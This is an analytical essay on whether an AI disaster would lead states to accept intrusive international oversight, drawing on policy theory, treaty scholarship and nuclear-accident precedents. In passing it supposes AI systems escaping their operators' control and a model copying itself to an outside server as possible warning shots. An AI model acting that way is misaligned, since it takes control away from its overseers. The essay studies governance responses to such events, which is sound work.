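# Whether a major AI crisis would make states accept intrusive international oversight

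## What intrusive oversight is, and why a crisis is expected to bring it

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that states, or a body they run together, check how other states and their companies build and use AI. Governments accept such checks in other fields. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, visit nuclear plants around the world to verify that nobody is diverting material to weapons. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. No government has committed to letting international inspectors into these companies' laboratories or data centres, and many researchers and company heads expect that only a disaster will change this.

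One of the bluntest versions of this expectation comes second-hand from the head of a leading AI company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a standard AI textbook, told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that the heads of these companies privately admit to enormous risks. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell recalled one of them calling the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Executives might think this way, Russell explained in Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, because he believes each wants to "disarm" but can't do it alone, since competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. In November 2026, *‘Godfather’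 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, repeated the comparison in its headline.

The executive's remark is weak evidence. Russell did not name the speaker, and the speaker was talking about regulation, which a government can impose at home. If the US Congress answered an AI disaster with a strict licensing law, the prediction would come true without any foreign inspections.

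Simon Chesterman, a professor of law at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, the IAEA came out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the trench warfare at Ypres and Passchendaele. He allows that states can sometimes move swiftly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but notes that they still struggle to act on climate change, a slow-moving crisis on which scientists largely agree. He thinks AI looks worse than climate change because it moves fast, there is no consensus about the problem, and states are even less willing to coordinate.

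His list includes only crises that were followed by new institutions, so at most it shows that institutions need crises. To find out whether crises tend to bring institutions, one would also have to count the crises after which little happened. The delays matter too. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest recent case for expecting a crisis to open the way to international oversight. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction grow too serious for governments and companies to ignore. It attributes this progress to crisis conditions, which "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution", rather than to sudden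 foresight among leaders. It also notes that past crises have frequently produced "governance of some kind", but have not reliably produced good governance.

### Six rungs of intrusiveness

Governance could mean anything from a yearly conference to a team of inspectors with the right to enter any building. The ladder below ranks the main oversight powers from least to most intrusive. It is an aid to comparison and has no legal standing. In the ladder, "loss of control" means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop it.

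| Rung | What a state accepts | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information exchange | States share science and experience and owe each other nothing specific | Experts from many countries write a yearly report on AI risks |
| 2. Notification duty | A state must tell others when a defined accident or incident happens | A government must tell other states within a day or two of a loss-of-control incident in one of its laboratories |
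| 3. Review by consent | Other states question a state's own reports, or outside experts visit when it invites them | A government describes how it supervises its AI developers and answers other governments' questions |
| 4. Mandatory assessment | A state must let outside assessors in on a regular basis, at declared sites or institutions | Assessors visit every data centre on an agreed list once a year and check which models the operators trained there |
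| 5. Short-notice inspection | Inspectors may come at short notice and go to places the state has not declared | Inspectors enter an undeclared data centre two days after its power consumption arouses suspicion |
| 6. Power to order | An international body can order a halt or impose a penalty | The body orders a company to stop training a model, or fines the state that lets it go on |

A state's sovereignty cost is the secrecy, freedom of action or advantage it gives up by accepting outside oversight, and this cost rises with each rung. On rung 1, a government tells others only what it chooses to. A notification duty removes the option of staying silent, which is already uncomfortable, since by reporting that a system has escaped its operators a government also reveals to rivals that somebody has built a system able to do so. Under review by consent, the government still writes its own account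 and can decline to invite anyone. From rung 4 upwards, it can no longer refuse a visit, and for AI that exposes three things that states and companies guard closely.

The most sensitive item is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid for the chips, electricity or research that went into it. An assessor could in principle check some facts about a data centre, such as how many chips it holds, without access to the weights. But someone has to run a model to find out what it can do, and look at its training to find out how the company made it.

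Intrusive oversight would also expose commercial secrets. Companies treat their training data, model designs and safety test results as proprietary, and competition in AI rewards secrecy and speed. Foreign assessors who saw all this would learn a good deal about how to catch up.

Military uses of AI become harder to hide as inspectors' rights of access widen, because the same general-purpose model can answer a customer's question and help plan a military operation. Early in 2026, as Chesterman recounts, Anthropic fell out publicly with the US Department of Defense over the use of its Claude models for lethal decisions and mass domestic surveillance. In June, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,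 Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An inspector at a commercial AI laboratory may therefore be inspecting a military supplier. For a defence ministry, the right to enter undeclared sites makes this worse, because those sites are often the ones a state wants to hide.

At rung 6, a state also loses the freedom to decide for itself. A state that obeys an order to halt a training run falls behind any rival that ignores a similar order.

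The ordering is rough because scope matters as well as rung. A duty to report accidents in military AI systems could easily burden a government more than annual visits to companies that make customer-service chatbots. The ordering also doesn't show whether a commitment is binding, since states can promise to notify each other in a declaration that has no legal force.

### Where AI arrangements stood in mid-2026

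Before the AI incidents of 2026 began to move governments, the global arrangements for AI all stood on rung 1.

The UN's AI governance bodies have the widest membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted that August, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly asked the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It gave the Dialogue up to two days a year for governments, companies and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. It also confined both bodies to the non-military domain, which excludes the uses that states guard most closely.

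Both have kept within those limits. The panel presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise its evidence. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with delegations from 163 countries and ended with a co-chairs' summary of the discussions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power. Most other groups put safety first.

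Specialists cooperate more closely in a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable. The guidance is useful, but it gives no institute the right to enter another country's laboratories. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the members had dropped the word "safety" from the network's name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

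The summits have moved in the same direction. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 to discuss AI safety. By the 2025 meeting in Paris the theme was "AI Action", and Chesterman writes that many attendees found it closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing the technology. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, promises shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". It describes the frameworks it mentions as voluntary, and several of them as non-binding too. The declaration requires so little that it was easy to sign, and the United States and China both endorsed it. The American endorsement was notable because, as Brookings pointed out, the United States had refused to join the Paris statement a year earlier.

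China has meanwhile been building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Experts at a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the organization as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments.

Most binding rules on AI apply within a single state or, in the case of the European Union's AI Act, within a bloc. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it does not oblige the United States or China to admit inspectors.

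### What the United States and China object to

Michael Kratsios (2026), director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He described the international efforts he wanted countries to avoid as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He thus rejected the bottom rungs of the ladder as pointless and the top ones as intolerable.

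The United States has applied the argument even to rung 1. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against; 117 states voted in favour. According to the UN account of the meeting, the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She also argued that the UN should not try to regulate technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Yet the United States belongs to the network of institutes, whose work is no closer to inspection than the panel's. Its resistance to rung 1 therefore seems to have more to do with the UN than with sharing information.

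Chatham House attributes the American position to the country's lead in AI. Many of the world's largest AI companies are American, so Washington has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. It has mostly chosen not to. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Since the US government does not require companies to admit its own officials, it is unlikely to require them to admit foreign ones.

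According to the Chatham House analysis, Beijing cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That rules out rung 4 and everything above it in any form that involves looking inside the models. Chatham House quotes no Chinese official in support of this judgement, and in public China talks mostly about other issues. At the February vote its delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and at the Geneva Dialogue its ambassador chose the theme of "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The judgement is still plausible, because a country that is behind in the race and trying to catch up has strong reasons to hide both its methods and its progress.

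Chatham House traces both positions to the hope that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, would give one country an advantage its rivals could not match. A state that believes this will see any delay as a possible defeat. Chesterman and Hall (2026) do not treat this rivalry as the main problem. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they argue that all states, whatever their geopolitical alignment, face a technology that private companies develop with minimal public oversight. The two accounts are compatible. The companies also have their own objection to oversight, because transparency and verification cost them money and could lose them their lead.

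Some obstacles would remain even if governments were willing to accept oversight. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or voluntarily show them. The British government gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House compares unfavourably with what major laboratories spend in a week. A disaster might persuade governments to admit inspectors within days, but training those inspectors would take longer.

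### Warning shots, and two separate questions

People who hope that an accident will break the deadlock often speak of a warning shot, meaning an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain to governments and the public. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross agreed red lines, and model failures that reveal people had less control than they assumed. An event can fall short of catastrophe without making the larger danger plain. A week of frozen markets would hurt millions of people, but governments might conclude only that trading systems need better safeguards. An AI system that escaped its operators' control for an afternoon and harmed nobody could be a far clearer sign of worse to come, if officials learned of it and believed it.

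Claims that a warning shot will bring international oversight usually conflate the question of whether a crisis produces any international agreement with the question of which rung that agreement reaches. A conference that met within weeks and adopted a text on sharing information would be a success on the first question but would count for very little on the second, because states had already reached rung 1 on AI without a disaster.

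Chesterman and Hall want governments to start building an International Artificial Intelligence Agency without waiting for a crisis, beginning with a coalition of willing states, because they think guardrails are almost always cheaper before a disaster than repairs after it. The agency would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not license every model. Their proposal is on rung 1 and could reach rung 2 if incident reporting became mandatory, but it is well short of mandatory inspection. Earlier disasters have not always led states to accept more than that. Within five months of Chernobyl, states had agreed on a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents, while years of talks after COVID-19 produced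 weak texts.

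## Theories of how a shock changes what states will accept

Public policy scholars have explained how a disaster can draw a government's attention to a neglected problem. They have studied less what governments will then agree to with each other, which they mostly leave to scholars of treaties and international law. Both literatures matter for AI, because a disaster would have to change minds in several governments, and their new positions would then have to survive negotiation with each other.

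### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how problems reach governments, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in 1984. He started from the "garbage can" theory of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen had put forward in 1972. They described an organisation as a collection that includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). On this view, people usually have a remedy already and wait for a problem that suits it, rather than starting with a problem and searching for the best remedy.

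Kingdon applied the idea to government and divided policymaking into three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and remedies that people inside and outside government have developed. The political stream holds the conditions, such as the national mood, that make leaders willing or unwilling to act. The streams usually run separately, but occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which somebody can join the three and get a proposal onto the agenda. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put a great deal of time and energy into a cause, and when a window opens they show that their favoured solution fits the current problem.

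In John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, an AI system that escaped its operators' control would immediately enter the problem stream. A draft inspection treaty would belong to the policy stream, and the willingness of Washington and Beijing to negotiate would belong to the political stream. A disaster may also change that willingness, but someone would still have to draft the treaty.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts to another problem before officials have had time to consider options from scratch, so somebody may need to prepare a solution in advance. They write that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone uses them. This favours less intrusive forms of oversight. Diplomats can write a duty to report accidents in a few pages, but an inspection treaty has to settle which sites it covers, what inspectors may copy and who employs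 them. If nobody has worked on those questions beforehand, the window may well close before negotiators can settle them.

Kingdon built his theory to explain what gets onto an agenda, and other scholars later extended it to cover decisions and their execution. Critics say its users define its main terms loosely. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022. About two thirds were on health, governance or the environment, while defence and foreign relations shared the last 19 per cent with more than a dozen other fields. So the theory has rarely been tested on anything like an arms treaty, which would need policy windows to open in several countries at about the same time.

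Kingdon thought that a problem often needs a push to get attention, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, considers this too loose and prefers to reserve the term "focusing event" for something sudden and unpredictable that "bowls over everything on the agenda" (Birkland 2018). His earlier book *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as sudden and rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at practically the same time.

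That last condition excludes many possible AI incidents. If a company discovers that a model has copied itself to an outside server and tells two officials in confidence, the event may alarm them without drawing anyone else's attention. Slow harms, such as job losses, don't meet the requirement that the event be sudden.

An event that does qualify gives advocates an argument and the public a reason to listen. Birkland (2009) notes that the September 11 attacks significantly changed how the public saw the risk of terrorism, and that disasters with many deaths create domestic pressure to "do something". A tougher law at home can relieve that pressure. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, stresses that the effect of such events varies with the time and the policy field. Birkland is also wary of the appealing idea that a disaster makes clear what the "real" problem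 was. Supporters of rival remedies can each cite the same disaster as proof that they were right.

### Chatham House's four factors

The Chatham House paper discussed earlier also tries to explain why some crises change governance more than others. Chatham House drew on desk research and interviews about the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, and identified four factors: how people frame the event, whether authority becomes concentrated and legitimate, whether institutions already offer a pathway for decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives align.

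Framing determines whether people see a crisis as an isolated failure, which calls for a repair, or as a danger shared by many countries, which can justify exceptional measures. Suppose an AI system shut down part of a power grid. The company that sold it would have a strong incentive to blame poor configuration, while safety researchers might see proof that nobody can reliably control such systems. Only the researchers' explanation would give anyone a reason to negotiate with foreign governments.

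Authority tends to concentrate during an emergency, so certain officials, regulators or experts can bypass the people who would normally block a decision. Decisions come quickly if others accept that authority as legitimate, but the response fragments or stalls if they contest it. After an AI disaster, this concentration of authority could work against international oversight, because the officials who gain power might well be those responsible for national security, who have the strongest professional reasons to keep foreigners out of the laboratories.

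Pathways are the legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action. According to the paper, crises "accelerate the use of these mechanisms, but rarely create them from scratch". The IAEA, for example, already existed when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded. For AI, governments could turn to the UN's new panel and Dialogue, or to the network of testing institutes, but none of these has ever inspected anything abroad.

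Aligned incentives matter most after the emergency has passed, because reform lasts if enough powerful actors still want it. Policy entrepreneurs can help by building coalitions and ordering decisions so that they are hard for opponents to reverse. Chatham House attributes part of the response to the financial crisis to symmetric harm, since all the major economies had failing banks at once. An AI disaster that hurt the United States far more than China, or the reverse, would give the less damaged country a reason to press ahead with AI development.

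The four factors are sensible, but they rest on only three cases. Chatham House picked the cases for their variety and knew how each one ended, and in hindsight it is easy to find bad framing and weak authority wherever a response failed. The paper also uses "governance change" broadly, counting the response to WannaCry as a success although it produced almost no international rules. A crisis could therefore satisfy all four factors and still leave states at the lowest level of oversight.

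### Sovereignty cost and the appeal of soft law

In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal asked why states choose such different kinds of agreement. Sovereignty costs were central to their answer. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, quotes their description of these costs, which range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through the loss of authority over a whole field of decisions, to more fundamental encroachments on the state.

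Abbott and Snidal defined hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that states authorize a third party to interpret and apply. Soft law weakens one or more of these elements, with vaguer wording, less binding promises, or no role for a third party. States often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on, leaves room to adjust when a subject's future is uncertain, helps states with different interests compromise, and takes less of their sovereignty. Abbott and Snidal expected sovereignty costs to be high where an agreement touches national security and lower in technical matters. AI involves both, since agreeing on how to score a benchmark is a technical matter and opening a laboratory that supplies the military touches national security.

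Soft law can occur on any rung of the ladder, since the rungs do not depend on how binding a promise is. States give up more sovereignty as they delegate more, because from rung 4 upwards somebody outside the state decides what to look at. Hathaway thinks an agreement without delegation probably takes little or no sovereignty from a state. She finds Abbott and Snidal's definition of sovereignty costs too broad because, read literally, it would cover any treaty that changes what a state does.

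States can accept a prohibition but resist letting an international court judge their compliance. The UN Genocide Convention of 1948 lets any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but many states ratified it with reservations that rejected this clause or required their express consent before a case could proceed.

Hathaway argues that critics exaggerate the drawbacks of delegation, because a state that agrees to delegate is using its sovereignty and may achieve ends it could not reach alone. This is a fair reply to people who object to international bodies on principle, but it does less to answer the practical worry about AI inspections, since a government that consents to a visit cannot recover a copied model by withdrawing from the treaty later.

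### Why states sign shallow agreements readily

Most states comply with most of their treaties most of the time, and states rarely punish violations. In the 1990s a group of scholars that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that better dispute procedures, technical help and transparency would do more to improve compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance is high and punishment rare, but rejected the group's conclusion about enforcement.

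They compared the argument to that of a school board member who has cut music funding. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about as many mistakes in each, and decides that rehearsals are a waste. But an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

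Downs and colleagues measure the depth of cooperation by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The treaty holds only if a cheater expects to lose at least as much as it gains, because the other country would raise its own tariffs for a time in response. In their calculation, a cut of 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.

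Past agreements give some support to the view that treaties often require little change from states, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. The first strategic arms accord between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and allowed submarine missiles to increase. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Governments did deepen their trade commitments over time, and when they created the World Trade Organization they also made retaliation against cheats more automatic.

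The START treaty is evidence against the argument by Downs and colleagues that deep agreements generally need enforcement. It cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 per cent and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, and suggest that START may be less deep than it looks because the Soviet political system that built the missiles had collapsed. They could be right, but no one can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so it is too easy to reclassify a counterexample as shallow.

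The Chayeses also argued that transparency can deter cheating even if no penalty follows, because a government that expects others to discover a violation has less to gain from it. Downs and colleagues counter with the example of the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War. According to one historian, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it knew about. Inspectors who found a hidden data centre would likewise accomplish little if governments did not respond.

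An intrusive treaty may not be deep, because it may not change how its members behave. A country with no frontier AI developers could easily accept short-notice inspections, since inspectors would find nothing and its behaviour wouldn't change. A treaty among a hundred such countries would reach rung 5 but be completely shallow. Judging what a crisis achieved therefore requires knowing which states accepted inspectors, as well as how many signed.

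### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple inequality combines the two literatures. Suppose that a government accepts a rung of the ladder when

p × D × e > S

Here p is the chance of catastrophe as the government sees it, D is the loss a catastrophe would bring, e is the share of the risk that the rung would remove, and S is the loss of sovereignty, in the same units as D. The government accepts the rung once p is greater than S / (D × e).

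The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. D is 1,000 throughout. A duty to notify other states of accidents removes little risk and imposes little burden, so e is 0.05 and S is 1. Inspection removes more risk but imposes a much greater burden, so e is 0.4 and S is 40.

| Rung | Share of risk removed (e) | Sovereignty cost (S) | Threshold for p | Benefit at p = 0.01 | Benefit at p = 0.05 |
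|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5, so refuse | 2.5, so accept |
| Inspection | 0.4 | 40 | 0.10 | 4, so refuse | 20, so refuse |
| Inspection, if the crisis doubles its cost | 0.4 | 80 | 0.20 | does not apply | 20, so refuse |

Inspection removes eight times as much risk as notification but costs forty times as much, so the government's estimated probability of a disaster, p, must be five times as high for it to accept inspection as for it to accept notification. Even a large shock that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 would lead it to accept only notification.

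The last row describes a crisis that raises both p and S. If an AI system disabled a country's electricity supply, for example, defence ministries would learn that such systems are dangerous and also that they make powerful weapons. With S at 80, the threshold for inspection doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. A shock that raised p to 0.15 would have been enough for states to accept inspection at the old value of S, but it is not enough at the new one.

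Preparation affects the other terms. At p = 0.05, the government in the example would accept inspection if S fell below 20. A method of checking data centres without exposing model weights might lower S that far. Existing pathways, as Chatham House uses the term, might have a similar effect if they gave governments an inspectorate they had learned to trust.

Time also matters, because fear fades. Suppose that p jumps to 0.12 in the week of the disaster and falls to 0.06 a year later. Inspection passes the test during the first months but fails it by the time the negotiators have a text, while notification passes throughout. A government that can have notification alone will also ask whether inspection would be better. With these numbers, it is better only when p exceeds about 0.11, slightly above the point at which inspection would be worth having by itself, so an easy agreement can make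 a harder one less urgent.

### What the example leaves out

The government in the example decides alone, but real governments consider each other's choices. If a rival refuses inspection, inspecting only one of the two leading AI states might remove a tenth of the risk instead of four tenths. The threshold would then rise from 0.10 to 0.40, and higher still if the inspected state lost some of its lead. But reciprocity can make inspection more attractive, since a government that admits the other side's inspectors can see the other side's laboratories in return.

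Bargaining power is missing too. Goldsmith and Levinson's *Law for States* (2009) describes the common view that international law binds only states that consent to it, and that its content therefore often reflects what powerful states want. A powerful state can try to write rules that put the burden on others, so that S is low for itself and high for everybody else. After the financial crisis, developing countries had little say in rules that affected them.

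S also differs among the people and groups who shape a government's decisions. Hathaway cites the political scientist Robert Putnam's description of diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments while domestic groups press them at home. An American president might accept inspectors but fail to win the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. A year after the disaster, a company whose secrets are at stake has more reason to keep lobbying than a frightened voter has to keep writing letters.

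Finally, some states accept inspectors because somebody threatens them. If R is the harm a state would suffer by refusing, it accepts when p × D × e + R is greater than S. At p = 0.01, the government in the example gains only 4 from inspection, but it would still accept if R were more than 36. Fear of the technology has almost nothing to do with that decision. It is hard to imagine who could make such a threat to the United States or China.

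### What to look for in the historical cases

With these additions, the example yields predictions that the record of earlier crises can test:

- States should accept information exchange and notification soon after a disaster, and mandatory assessment or inspection seldom.
- Agreements should come fastest where an institution and a draft were already at hand.
- Where governments dispute the cause of a disaster, their estimates of the danger should not rise together, and the resulting text should be weak however many people died.
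- A disaster that makes a technology look more valuable to the military should make inspection of it harder to obtain.
- Where strong inspection powers did follow a crisis, there should be some explanation besides alarm: the inspectors saw nothing secret, the inspected state was under threat, or rivals gained equal access to each other.

The clearest evidence against this account would be a case in which a powerful state let inspectors into a sensitive programme within a year or two of a disaster, under no threat and with no equivalent access in return. A few such cases would give real support to the view that an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl would make states accept intrusive oversight.

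Testing the predictions takes care because nobody recorded p or S at the time. Anyone who knows that a state refused inspection can claim that its sovereignty cost must have been high, and the inequality will then fit every case. Estimating the cost from what was known before the crisis avoids this problem. The relevant facts are whether the state had turned inspectors away in that field and what they would have seen if it had let them in.

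## Nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power offers a good first test of these predictions because three serious accidents happened in one industry while the same international agency, the IAEA, was in place. At the time of each accident, in 1979, 1986 and 2011, the IAEA could recommend reactor safety standards but not impose them, and its safety experts visited only countries that invited them. Only the 1986 accident, at Chernobyl, quickly led to a treaty.

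### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the cooling failed in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators made mistakes, and part of the core melted. Hardly any radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area voluntarily. According to an essay on AI warning shots by The Option Space, an online newsletter, the federal regulator then reformed operator training and emergency planning, and in December the industry set up and funded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute wrote standards, inspected its members' plants and tracked their performance, so the operators of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers.

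After the Three Mile Island accident, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and safety authorities in other countries changed their emergency plans and training, but nobody pressed for a treaty. The Option Space argues that this was because the accident exposed failures in American regulation and no gap in international law, but there was a gap. No general treaty in 1979 obliged a state to warn its neighbours of a reactor accident, and there was still none when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986. Foreign governments had little reason to mind in 1979 because almost no radiation had escaped.

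The accident did speed up two voluntary schemes, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. The agency had long wanted states to report incidents at their power plants to a common system, but had met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential or proprietary. A body of the OECD, the club of mostly Western industrial countries, began a trial of its own system in January 1980, and the IAEA opened it to all interested members in 1983. In 1982 the IAEA also began offering Operational Safety Review Teams, which spend about three weeks at a plant, study how the staff run it, and send recommendations to the government that invited them. Fischer lists seven such visits before 1986, none of them to the Soviet Union, whose nuclear industry in his view seemed to learn little from Three Mile Island. Governments could stay out of both schemes, so the schemes reached rung 3 at most.

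### Chernobyl: five months from explosion to treaty

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power essential equipment during a shutdown. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off some safety systems when the power surged and explosions tore the reactor open. The reactor's design was unstable at low power. Hinderstein (2026) writes in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that the Soviet authorities had kept this flaw from the operators. Fallout reached more than twenty countries, and about 116,000 people had to leave their homes that year.

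| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Reactor 4 explodes |
| 28 April | Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detect abnormal radiation. Under Swedish pressure, Moscow admits an accident but plays it down |
| Early May | Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, visits the Soviet Union and sees the damaged plant from the air. Leaders of seven large industrial countries, meeting in Tokyo, call for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents |
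| May and June | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves plans for two conventions |
| 21 July to 15 August | Government experts draft both texts in Vienna |
| 25 to 29 August | Soviet experts explain the accident to more than 500 specialists from around the world |
| 24 to 26 September | A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopts the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a companion convention on emergency assistance |
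| 27 October | The notification convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force |

Fischer calls this a speed record for preparing and approving intergovernmental agreements. The drafting took only four weeks, partly because the experts did not start from nothing. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), which summarises the opening speeches of the special session, the American delegate described the assistance convention as the culmination of an idea his country had put forward some years earlier. In Kingdon's terms, somebody already had a solution and was waiting for a problem. It also helped that the notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. About 60 states had signed the conventions by November, according to the United Nations record of a speech by Blix to the General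 Assembly.

Soviet conduct also changed over the summer. Fischer writes that at the August meeting the Soviet experts were "quite free and frank" about most of the defects in the reactor's design and operating procedures. In September several governments thanked Moscow for this, although the American delegate said the session would have been unnecessary if one country had met its international responsibilities.

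### What the notification duty requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires states to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or process nuclear fuel, waste sites, transport, and the radioactive sources that power some spacecraft.

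A state that has such an accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly supply what it knows about the cause and likely course of the accident, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation monitoring results, and the protective measures it has taken outside the site. It must send updates as the emergency develops. Every party must keep a contact point open at all hours, and the IAEA passes on the information it receives.

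Under the convention, the state where an accident happens decides whether the release matters to other countries. The IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that Italy declined to join the experts' consensus on the draft for this reason. Its delegate wanted the duty to notify to cover every accident that created an emergency outside the plant, without any further judgement. Switzerland asked for a numerical definition of "radiological safety significance". The convention includes neither proposal, and it probably would not have covered Three Mile Island.

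The convention covers military reactors, which Blix welcomed because it makes no difference to a neighbouring country whether a radioactive cloud comes from a civilian or a military installation. But under Article 3, states "may" report accidents with nuclear weapons and are not required to. Argentina's delegate blamed the omission on certain nuclear-weapon states, and India's said that defence services in some countries appeared to have objected, leaving a text with "congenital flaws", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987). At the same session the United States, France and China promised to voluntarily report other accidents with cross-border effects. So even on rung 2, five months after Chernobyl, states kept the right not to report accidents with the weapons they most wanted to keep secret.

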